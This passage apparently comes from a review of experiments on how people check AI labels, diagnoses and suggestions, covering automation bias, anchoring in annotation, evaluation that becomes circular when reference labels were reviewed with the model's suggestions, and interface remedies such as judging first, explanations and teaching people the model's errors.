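In the studies described so far, reviewers' errors were mostly failures to reject wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people with relevant training had the opposite problem, rejecting correct answers. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public recruited through the research platform Prolific judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Praise had to be specific and credit effort to count as effective, so "good job" on its own failed.

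The advice came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each participant judged 20 replies without AI and 20 in each of four versions with AI. The researchers chose the replies so that GPT-4 was wrong on 4 of every 20, and made sure its first five suggestions in each set were right. The table covers the version that showed GPT-4's label with no explanation.

| | Trained tutors | Prolific participants |
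|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4's label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Undercorrection rate | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Overcorrection rate | 20.6% | 13.4% |

GPT-4 alone would have scored 80%. Out of 100 labels, of which 20 were wrong, the tutors corrected about 7 errors and introduced about 16. The Prolific participants corrected about 5 and introduced about 11, so they were more accurate than the tutors. Across all the AI versions, people did slightly better with advice than without, but neither group's average reached 80% in any version.

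Both groups were about equally bad at telling GPT-4's mistakes from its correct labels, with a *d′* of about 0.4 calculated from their average rates. The tutors caught more errors because they disagreed with GPT-4 more often, whether it was right or wrong. At these rates, neither group's review would improve the results unless GPT-4 were wrong on more than about 35% of items.

Chen and colleagues also tested written reasons and highlighted passages as explanations for GPT-4's labels. Written reasons led people to accept more of the labels, both right and wrong, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy.

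The results from these tutors may not generalise to other experts. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were no better at the task than the public. Two senior tutors decided the correct answers, with a learning scientist settling their disagreements, so some of the overrides counted as mistakes may have been defensible.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The study tested access to a chatbot, not the checking of its labels, and nobody measured why the model's advantage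 disappeared. Physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

### Wrong medical advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

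The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If these averages cover all six cases and the whole loss fell on the three with errors, reasoning scores on those three fell by about 28 points.

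The comparison group received correct suggestions, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. As Sánchez points out, every physician had taken the course, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison and can't show whether the course helped.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, suggests why a general warning about AI errors may not be enough. After using AI, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could tell that their answers had changed, but apparently not whether they had improved.

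### When training protects people

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from experience in a breast-imaging simulation. Twenty radiology residents read 15 written cases, each with a sentence giving the AI's estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case, and about half of the estimates they saw were wrong.

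With reasonable estimates, residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases. With wrong estimates, this fell to 45.3%. The accuracy of residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. In the malignant cases, a falsely reassuring estimate cut the junior residents' accuracy from 92% (23 of 25 answers) to 48% (12 of 25). Each group had ten residents.

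The junior residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the reasonable ones. The senior residents gave the wrong estimates a 1. Many of the juniors seem to have had some doubt but not enough knowledge to act on it.

Experience protected radiologists much less in an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

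| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists lost 37 points, while the senior residents in the simulation lost one or two. The difference is probably partly due to the evidence each group had. The residents read a description of the scan, so they could compare the AI's number with findings already put into words. The radiologists had to interpret an image, and a suggestion can affect what a person thinks they see. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. But there were only ten senior residents, so chance could account for part of the difference.

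People who check labels on comments or essays are closer to the residents, since the evidence is text on the screen. That is mildly encouraging for tools in which specialists review material from their own field. But Chen's tutors also worked from text, and they caught few of GPT-4's errors. Unlike the senior residents' training, theirs had not made them better at the task itself. The senior residents beat the juniors by 13 points when both saw right estimates, whereas the tutors did no better than the public even without AI. An organisation choosing reviewers could test this by having candidates label some items unaided, which may be a better guide than their job titles.

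Wrong advice can mislead people whether it comes from an AI or a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. Wrong advice from a person was also a problem in Goulas and colleagues' experiment, but the AI label had an extra effect on harsh marks, so whether the source matters may depend on the task.

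An AI can also mislead people by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain. Without the AI, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that it missed. With the AI, they found 39%. This study was also small and included far more errors than a clinic would see. The nearest equivalent in text analysis is a filter that discards a relevant comment, although the radiology readers could still see the whole image.

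### From planted errors to tools that rarely err

The experiments differ in their tasks, in the people they used and in how often the answers were wrong.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Answers they checked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | US members of the public | Emissions figures | 57% of scored items |
| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers | One mark each | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues | Tutors and members of the public | Labels for praise | 20% |
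| ChatGPT-4o trial | Physicians with AI training | Diagnoses | 50% in the flawed-advice group |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Radiology residents | Cancer risk estimates | About 50% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | Mammogram ratings | 30% |

Researchers use high error rates because they need enough errors to count. But people may behave differently when errors are rare, and work on visual search suggests that they would miss more of them. Beck's participants did not adjust to the difference between 40% and 70% error rates, but that comparison covered only ten tables, and we can infer little from it about a 2% error rate.

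Even at a constant catch rate, review helps less as errors become rarer. In Beck's experiment without the BlackBerry table, people caught about 67% of errors and rejected about 10% of right figures. If they replaced every error they caught with the right value, and every right figure they rejected became an error, reviewing 1,000 figures would reduce 571 errors to about 231. But it would increase 100 errors to about 123, and 20 to about 105. Review would add more errors than it removed if fewer than about 13% of the figures were wrong to begin with.

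Experiments with many planted errors also measure the overcorrection rate poorly. The teachers in Goulas's experiment saw only wrong marks, so a teacher who distrusted every mark would have done very well, and the experiment could not show how many right marks that teacher would spoil. Chen's experiment measures overcorrection better because 16 of every 20 labels were right. Overcorrection also did more damage there than in the other experiments.

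Catch rates depend on the kind of error as well as the number. Researchers often plant errors that are large or easy to define, such as a mark three points too low or a cancer risk off by 40 percentage points, but a model's own mistakes may fall on harder items. In Chen's experiment, people working without AI were wrong on 52% to 54% of the items that GPT-4 had mislabelled, compared with 22% to 25% of the items it had labelled correctly. Seeing GPT-4's label made people do even worse on the items it had mislabelled.

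If better models stop swapping digits before they stop misapplying definitions, a growing share of the remaining errors will be of the kind that Beck's participants caught 31% of the time. If that share reached 90% and people caught 80% of the other errors, they would catch about 36% of errors overall, even if they were as skilled and attentive as before. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments tracked how the mix of errors changes from one model to the next.

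Differences between groups in the same experiment are probably a more reliable guide than the catch rates themselves. Swapped digits should still be easier to spot than misapplied rules when a model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but there is less reason to expect the catch rate to stay at 82%. Testing that at a 2% error rate would be slow, because a reviewer would have to check 50 tables on average to encounter one error. That would take 40 minutes at the 48 seconds per table that Beck's participants averaged after the first three.

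## Experiments on judgements with several defensible answers

Many of the labels that analysts give to comments and interviews can't be checked the way a teacher checks a test score, by counting the correct answers. Suppose a woman says she read up on the COVID-19 vaccine before booking an appointment, and the codebook has a label for people who based their decision on data. One careful reader applies the label, while another would apply it only if she mentioned a study. If a model applies it and a reviewer accepts it, there may be no error to catch.

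When a person and a model disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the coding rules may support both answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three PhD students applied the same written rules to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Any two students agreed on about 99% of texts for negative campaigning but only 53% for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. All but the oldest of the 13 LLMs agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed among themselves more often on texts that divided the students. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the texts and the rules.

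Disagreement between annotators can also come from plain mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explain each answer. At least a month later, the same people judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it. By this test, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, but the 500 sentence pairs still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each.

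This took each annotator about 41 hours, and few projects have that much time. Researchers who study the effect of a model's suggestions usually compare the labels of two groups instead, one that sees the suggestions while labelling the texts and one that doesn't. If the groups are otherwise alike, a systematic difference between their labels comes from the suggestions. The comparison measures how far people moved towards the model's answers, but not whether their own answers improved.

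### Five readers for every quote

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, made this comparison with crowdworkers and two sets of recorded community conversations. People in New York had talked about vaccine decisions and the help they received during the pandemic, and people in Boston had talked about local problems before a mayoral election. The researchers took 200 quotes from each set and used a codebook of 20 labels for New York and one of 41 labels for Boston. Five people read each quote and ticked every label that applied. A label counted if at least three people chose it.

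For the New York quotes, one group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels from GPT-4, shown as plain text after the quote, as text disclosing that they came from AI, or as boxes already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with the Boston quotes and with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The number of annotators is 350 in the published paper but 410 in a preprint. The lower number fits the design, because seven rounds of 200 quotes with five readers per quote make 7,000 readings, or 20 per person.

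The labels left room for interpretation, and some of the suggestions were hard to defend. On one screen, a speaker praises a place called Phipps for its children's activities and for helping people get jobs. GPT-4 suggested "Employers", although the codebook limits that label to workplaces that influenced a health decision, and the speaker mentions no such decision. The codebook's example for fear of the virus, as printed in the preprint, is also unhelpful, because it is a remark about a church that helped with childcare, apparently copied from another label.

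Schroeder and colleagues measured overlap as the share of GPT-4's labels that the human group also gave. The table shows the New York results.

| Readers who had to choose the label | Blind | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions, so telling people that the labels came from AI did not prevent the effect. Highlighting the boxes produced the most unanimous agreement. With Llama's suggestions, the overlap at three of five was lower (65%).

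Agreement between annotators, which researchers often treat as a sign that the labels are reliable, rose here partly because everyone had seen the same suggestion. A majority vote can't correct for that influence, because all five people share it.

The suggestions did not save time. People spent 54.3 seconds on each quote without them, 66.2 seconds with highlighted boxes and about 78 seconds with text. In Boston, the average rose from 72.2 seconds to 84.4. People who saw suggestions also had to rate the suggestions' helpfulness, and nobody timed the rating separately, so rating may account for some or all of the increase.

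Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed about as many of the test questions mixed in with the quotes as people without suggestions did. Those questions were easy (nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed on the answers), so they could show only whether people still followed the basics. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), too, all the annotators called an LLM's labels and explanations extremely helpful. Annotators might give such favourable ratings because they have learned how to do the task or because they have stopped doing part of it.

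### A vaccine motive that became common

The extra labels changed what an analyst would conclude from the New York conversations. Annotators working blind found the motive of not wanting to catch the virus in 21 of the 200 quotes, getting back to normal in 16, and basing the decision on data in only 4. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the count for data rose to 19, tied for second place with getting back to normal, which also had 19. A health department might see little point in publishing more statistics after reading the blind results, but might make them a priority after reading the assisted ones.

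It is unclear which count is closer to the truth. The blind readers may have overlooked passing references to research, or the assisted readers may have accepted a label that barely applied. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range in such cases. The analyst identifies the ambiguous texts, then calculates the result once with all of them counted as "no" and once with all counted as "yes". If the 19 quotes include the original 4, and the other 15 could reasonably be labelled either way, the motive appears in 2% to 9.5% of quotes. Reporting this range, though it is wide, is more honest than reporting either number alone.

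Clearer rules can remove some of the ambiguity. When the students in that study received a clearer codebook for one task, their agreement with one another rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed with them more. Suggestions can raise agreement too, but they don't make the rule any clearer.

### Marking a model against its own suggestions

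Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with a set that people have approved. If those people saw the model's answers first, the test is partly circular.

Schroeder and colleagues measured this with F1, the measure that Sharma and colleagues used for DeTAILS. The two shares it combines are called precision (how many of the model's labels are in the reference set) and recall (how many of the reference labels the model gave). In terms of counts:

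F1 = 2 × matching labels / (model's labels + reference labels)

Suppose a model gives 100 labels and readers who haven't seen them also give 100, with 47 in common. F1 is 2 × 47/200, or 0.47. If a second group sees the model's labels before giving 100 of its own, and 79 match, F1 rises to 0.79 even though the model's labels haven't changed.

Schroeder and colleagues found that, across the 20 New York labels, GPT-4 scored an average of 0.47 against the majority of blind readers, who had not seen its suggestions, and 0.79 against the majority of people who had seen them as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people reviewed Llama's labels. The increase varied widely between labels. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for trust in community organisations but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of life after the pandemic, because blind readers and GPT-4 had already mostly agreed.

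A reference set reviewed with one model's suggestions may also distort comparisons with other models. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an average F1 of 0.62, well above the 0.44 they scored against blind readers' labels. Using labels that people had approved after seeing GPT-4's answers would therefore probably raise Llama's score too, though by less than GPT-4's. A model that labelled the quotes more as people do could score lower as a result.

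Blind labels keep the model's answers out of the reference set, but the blind score isn't necessarily the true one either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that crowdworkers agreed with the PhD students less than recent LLMs did, so some of GPT-4's low score may reflect labels that the crowd missed. When a quote is ambiguous, even careful readers may find two answers reasonable and have to choose one, and labelling blind doesn't make their choice the only correct answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial LLMs on rating toxic comments. The model that common validation methods selected performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

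### Policy experts and school plans

Crowdworkers paid to label unfamiliar conversations might be unusually easy to influence. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) instead tested four policy experts on long interviews about AI policy in India.

The experts first drew up lists of topics. Two of them worked without seeing GPT-4's list and found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into a list of 27. The other two saw GPT-4's list of 22 and cut it to a joint list of 12, mostly by merging or deleting topics. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of these topics did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended although it covered only about 6% of the material. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they might not have raised that topic.

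The experts then assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs in four other interviews. Each expert labelled one interview blind and corrected GPT-4's labels on another, so every interview had one blind set of labels and one corrected set. GPT-4's average precision was 44.0% against the blind labels and 71.4% against the corrected ones, and its average recall rose from 57.7% to 79.5%. These averages correspond to a rise in F1 from about 0.50 to 0.75, close to the increase among the crowdworkers. Chance-adjusted agreement between the experts and GPT-4 rose from 43.9% to 71.5%.

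Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts got much faster. Their average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute, but this average covers only three people because the fourth was interrupted. One sped up by 18%, while another went almost four times as fast. With so few experts and a different interview in each condition, the direction of the change is more dependable than its size.

*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with six analysts and improvement plans written by Missouri school principals. The study added a condition in which analysts saw an LLM's suggestions and were explicitly told to be sceptical of them because of anchoring. Each analyst labelled four plans in each condition.

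| | Blind | With suggestions | With suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the LLM | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning removed only about a tenth of the increase in agreement with the LLM, and with six analysts even that could be due to chance. Akter and colleagues conclude that simple warnings are not enough to prevent anchoring. Analysts also worked faster when warned, which would be surprising if the warning made them more careful, but practice may explain the speed because everyone did the blind plans first and the warned ones last. This order may also have weakened the warning, because analysts were already used to working with suggestions. The next section covers other remedies, such as changing when the suggestion appears.

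Akter and colleagues analysed the time spent on an earlier set of plans and found no significant saving from suggestions, with or without the warning. They suggest that analysts spent time checking the LLM's labels against their own opinions.

The suggestions also did not significantly change how often analysts found each of the 13 topics. This is consistent with the large rise in agreement, because an analyst who moves "attendance" from one paragraph to another to match the LLM raises agreement without changing the total. But the test was too small to rule out changes that would matter. Blind analysts found attendance in 31% of passages, and the estimated effect of suggestions was a drop of 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −17 to +10. An effect as large as the one on the New York vaccine motive could have gone undetected.

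### Whether following advice is a bias

Schroeder, Choi and Akter all describe the influence of the suggestions as anchoring. Collins (2025) objects to the term in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*. In the classic experiment on anchoring, people watched researchers spin a rigged wheel and then estimated what proportion of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The number on the wheel contained no information about the answer, so any influence it had was a mistake. A model's suggestion usually contains some information, and a person who ignored it would often do worse.

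Suppose a reader thinks a label has a 40% chance of applying to a quote, and so would leave it off. A model then suggests the label. If the model suggests that label for 80% of the quotes where it belongs and 20% of those where it doesn't, the suggestion is four times as likely when the label is right. The odds rise from 2:3 to 8:3, a probability of 73%, so the reader should now apply the label. An experiment would record a blind "no" and an assisted "yes", the same as for someone who accepted the suggestion without reading the quote.

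Rastogi and colleagues told people that an AI was 85% accurate at predicting which students would pass a course. The AI was about that accurate on the practice questions but much less accurate in the main test. People with the AI were more accurate than people without it when it was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy to anchoring. Collins points out that each change that made people resist wrong advice also made them resist right advice, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

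The same objection applies to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts gave an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, which the paper treats as moderate anchoring. But moving halfway is the best policy when two independent estimates are equally reliable. According to research cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people generally move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, even when averaging would be more accurate.

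A suggestion can also remind people of something they missed. With 20 labels to consider for every quote, a tired reader can easily forget one. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for clues about speakers in several languages and saw the LLM's answer only after giving their own. The LLM correctly found some examples they had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian. A blind comparison can't show whether someone accepted such a label because they agreed with it or because they deferred to the model.

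Collins's argument works best when people know how accurate the advice is. Schroeder's annotators didn't know this and never learned whether a suggestion was right, so it is hard to say how much weight they should have given it. A suggestion is also weaker evidence when the quote is ambiguous, because it shows how a model interprets the codebook, which may differ from what the community workers who wrote it meant.

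Evaluation would still be circular even if readers took advice reasonably. Five readers may each be right to give the model's suggestion some weight, but all five answers then partly reflect that suggestion. A researcher who counts the answers as five independent opinions, or uses them to grade the model, counts the suggestion several times.

### Learning or deference

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI's output should count as one reason among others and not replace a person's own judgement. Someone who reads the quote and lets the AI's suggestion settle a close call meets this standard, but may submit the same labels as someone who fails it by accepting every highlighted box.

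Some evidence suggests that people defer to AI. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people could consult an AI that was usually wrong. When nothing depended on their answers, those with the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so they must have given up some correct answers. When they earned money for accuracy, they asked for advice less and did better, so they evidently had knowledge they hadn't been using. However, these questions had right answers, and a bonus made no difference in Beck's experiment on emissions figures.

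If suggestions only reminded people of missing labels, people would add the ones they had forgotten and keep all the ones they would have found themselves. The precision and recall in the two expert studies allow an estimate of both. For every 100 labels the model gave, the number that people also gave equals the precision in per cent. Dividing this number by the recall gives the total number of labels people assigned.

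| Labels per 100 from the model | Shared with the model | Added by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy experts, blind | 44 | 31 | 75 |
| Policy experts, with suggestions | 71 | 19 | 90 |
| School-plan analysts, blind | 68 | 56 | 124 |
| School-plan analysts, with suggestions | 84 | 38 | 122 |
| School-plan analysts, with warning | 83 | 41 | 124 |

The number of labels that people added themselves fell by about a third in both studies, as estimated from published averages. Among the policy experts, it fell in all four interviews. The school-plan analysts gave almost the same number of labels in every condition, but more of their labels matched the LLM's. Reminding can't be the whole explanation. People may have learned from the LLM, deciding that its label fitted better than the one they would have chosen, or they may just have stopped looking once a paragraph had some plausible labels.

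A better test would have people label some quotes with suggestions and then, a few weeks later, label the same quotes and some new ones without them. People who had learned a broader meaning of "basing decisions on data" would keep applying it, while those who had deferred to the model would go back to their earlier habits. Weber-Genzel's rule could help, because a label that people reject when they review their own work was probably never a considered judgement. Even lasting change would show only that people had adopted the model's reading. To find out whether that reading was better, researchers would need the people who wrote the codebook to judge both sets of labels without knowing which was which.

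Mixing randomly chosen labels in with GPT-4's suggestions would test deference more directly. If annotators accepted the random labels nearly as often as GPT-4's, they could hardly be learning from the suggestions. If they rejected the random labels and kept the plausible ones, they would at least be reading the quotes. Varying the model's accuracy and telling annotators truthfully what it was would show whether they gave its advice sensible weight, as Collins expects. None of the three labelling studies did any of this.

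Labels on quotes without a matching suggestion could be informative too, because readers who apply them can't be deferring to a suggestion. The preprint by Schroeder and colleagues reports that GPT-4 labelled 12 quotes as basing decisions on data, while assisted readers gave 19 quotes that label. These counts would mean that readers extended the label to at least seven quotes on their own, as we would expect if they were learning. But with 12 suggestions and 19 labels, F1 can't exceed 0.77, and the preprint reports 0.81, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

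## Experiments on design changes meant to improve checking

If seeing a suggested label biases people towards it, a tool can hide the label until they have given their own answer. Designers have also tried showing the model's reasons, teaching people where it fails, splitting long texts into pieces, displaying error rates and adding a second model. Such changes may make reviewers better at telling wrong judgements from right ones (a higher *d′*) or only more suspicious of every judgement (a lower *c*).

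### Judging before seeing the model's answer

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Participants thought an AI system was helping them, but the researchers had set its assessments in advance. Each person judged three cases. The AI's assessment matched the statements in the first two and contradicted them in the third.

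One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group judged the case first and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. People who have already committed to an answer should notice if the AI's answer conflicts with theirs, while others might only adjust the AI's answer slightly. The table shows the results for the third case.

| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
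|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was right | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Changed the AI's assessment to the right one | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Changed it to "medium" | 43.2% | 46.1% |
| Kept the AI's wrong assessment | 13.5% | 19.7% |

People who judged the case before seeing the AI's wrong assessment gave much better first answers, but most of their advantage disappeared once they saw it. The remaining gap of 9 points was not statistically significant. Of the 49 people who had first judged the case correctly, at least 17 ended with a different answer. Few people in either group accepted the AI's wrong answer. Most of those who ended with an incorrect answer chose "medium", which was between the answer the statements supported and the AI's.

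A second experiment with 260 people dropped the more ambiguous statements and used nine cases, three of which had wrong AI assessments. The initial judgements of people who judged the cases before seeing the AI's assessments were 9 to 10 points closer, on a scale from 0 to 100, to what the statements indicated. After seeing the assessments, 31.3% of these people got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the assessments first.

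The interface may explain part of this, because people who already had an answer had to confirm or change the AI's answer rather than their own. Agudo and colleagues recommend letting the person decide, with the AI as a second opinion and someone else settling any disagreement, but they did not test this. They also describe two earlier experiments with better results. In one, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and they were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's and then revised it. In the other, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and those who answered first did better when the AI was wrong.

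*WhoSaidIt*, whose annotators also gave their own labels first, comes close to the recommended procedure. A senior expert reviewed some of their disagreements with the model and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The project did not compare this with showing the model's labels first. In earlier routine work, more than 90% of the labels people had applied were right for eight of the nine attributes, but for many attributes they had missed about half of the texts that should have been labeled. The true share missed is probably lower, because the project deliberately sampled texts on which people and the model disagreed. These results suggest that a tool could use the model after people have labeled the texts, only to propose missing labels and not to change existing ones.

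The main drawback of judging first is that someone has to label every item, which gives up most of the time a model could save. It is less clear how much judging first reduces the benefit of correct advice. In the two cases in the first experiment where the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who had seen its assessment judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not seen it yet. The difference shows how much the advice helped, but people who judge first still see the advice later, and Agudo and colleagues do not report the final answers these people gave in those cases. In the second experiment, where the statements were clearer, correct advice made no significant difference.

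### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

Many tools show a reason next to each label to help users spot wrong labels. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that the reasons given for wrong labels often look no worse than those given for right ones, in which case the reasons don't help users tell them apart.

In one experiment, 308 participants answered eight factual yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta got half of the questions wrong, but participants weren't told this. Each answer appeared alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Without sources, participants rated how well Theta justified its answers almost the same when the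 answers were right (5.52 out of 7) as when they were wrong (5.51).

An explanation like this is not evidence for the answer, because the reader would have seen an equally good one for the opposite answer. It still persuades people, because fluent, detailed writing usually comes from someone who knows the subject. It also makes them less likely to look further. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% without an explanation to 28% with one.

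The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. In the last two columns, which are based on the published averages, disagreeing with a wrong answer counts as a hit and disagreeing with a right one counts as a false alarm.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
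| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative *d′* means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The rows can still be compared. Explanations mainly raised *c*, meaning that people accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Sources mainly raised *d′*, as people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

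Without an explanation, sources added about 11 seconds per question when Theta was right and 30 when it was wrong, probably because some participants found a conflict and tried to resolve it. Explanations added 2 and 10 seconds, respectively. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect how careful they were. The links were also real and mostly accurate, but LLMs sometimes provide links that aren't.

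Highlighted passages did not significantly improve accuracy in Chen's experiment. The links in Kim's experiment gave people facts they didn't have. When an analyst checks a label, however, the source is the comment itself, so highlighting the passage that supports the label only points to words the analyst can already see.

### Contradictions as a warning sign

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers revealed the error by contradicting themselves. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, for example, Theta answered yes, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half.

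Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which would give reviewers evidence of an error. The experiment supports this idea only weakly, because the contradictions occurred by chance in three questions that may have been easier for other reasons, and most participants still agreed with the wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent.

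None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how many right answers reviewers would change because of such a warning. An LLM might well give the right label with a muddled reason, and a reviewer who treated every muddled reason as a sign of error would change some right labels.

### Teaching people where the model fails

A reviewer who knows that a model misreads sarcasm can watch for sarcastic comments. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that tries to find and describe such weaknesses automatically. Software groups the questions a model got wrong, an LLM describes what each group has in common, and users study the descriptions before working with the model.

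Mozannar and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that these lessons did not make people more accurate when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Stringham and colleagues reused the questions and lessons but measured how well people predicted when the model would fail. Their 20 participants saw 20 multiple-choice questions and said for each one whether they would use the AI, then took the lesson and went through the same questions again. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants made better predictions, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

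These results are compatible, because knowing that a model will fail on a question doesn't help someone who can't answer it either. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 four-option questions wrong. After a lesson, a person anticipates 9 more of these errors but also distrusts 4 more right answers, so their predictions of when the model is right improve by 5 points. If they have to guess on all 13 questions, they can expect to get about 2 of the 9 right and lose 3 of the 4. Their score with the AI falls by about one point, even though they now predict better when it is right.

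Stringham and colleagues therefore argue for measuring whether people can anticipate errors. This is a fair test of the lesson, but an analyst also needs the final labels to be right. The two measures should be more closely related for labelling than for exam questions, because someone who suspects the model has misread a sarcastic comment can usually read the comment and choose a better label. Neither study tested this.

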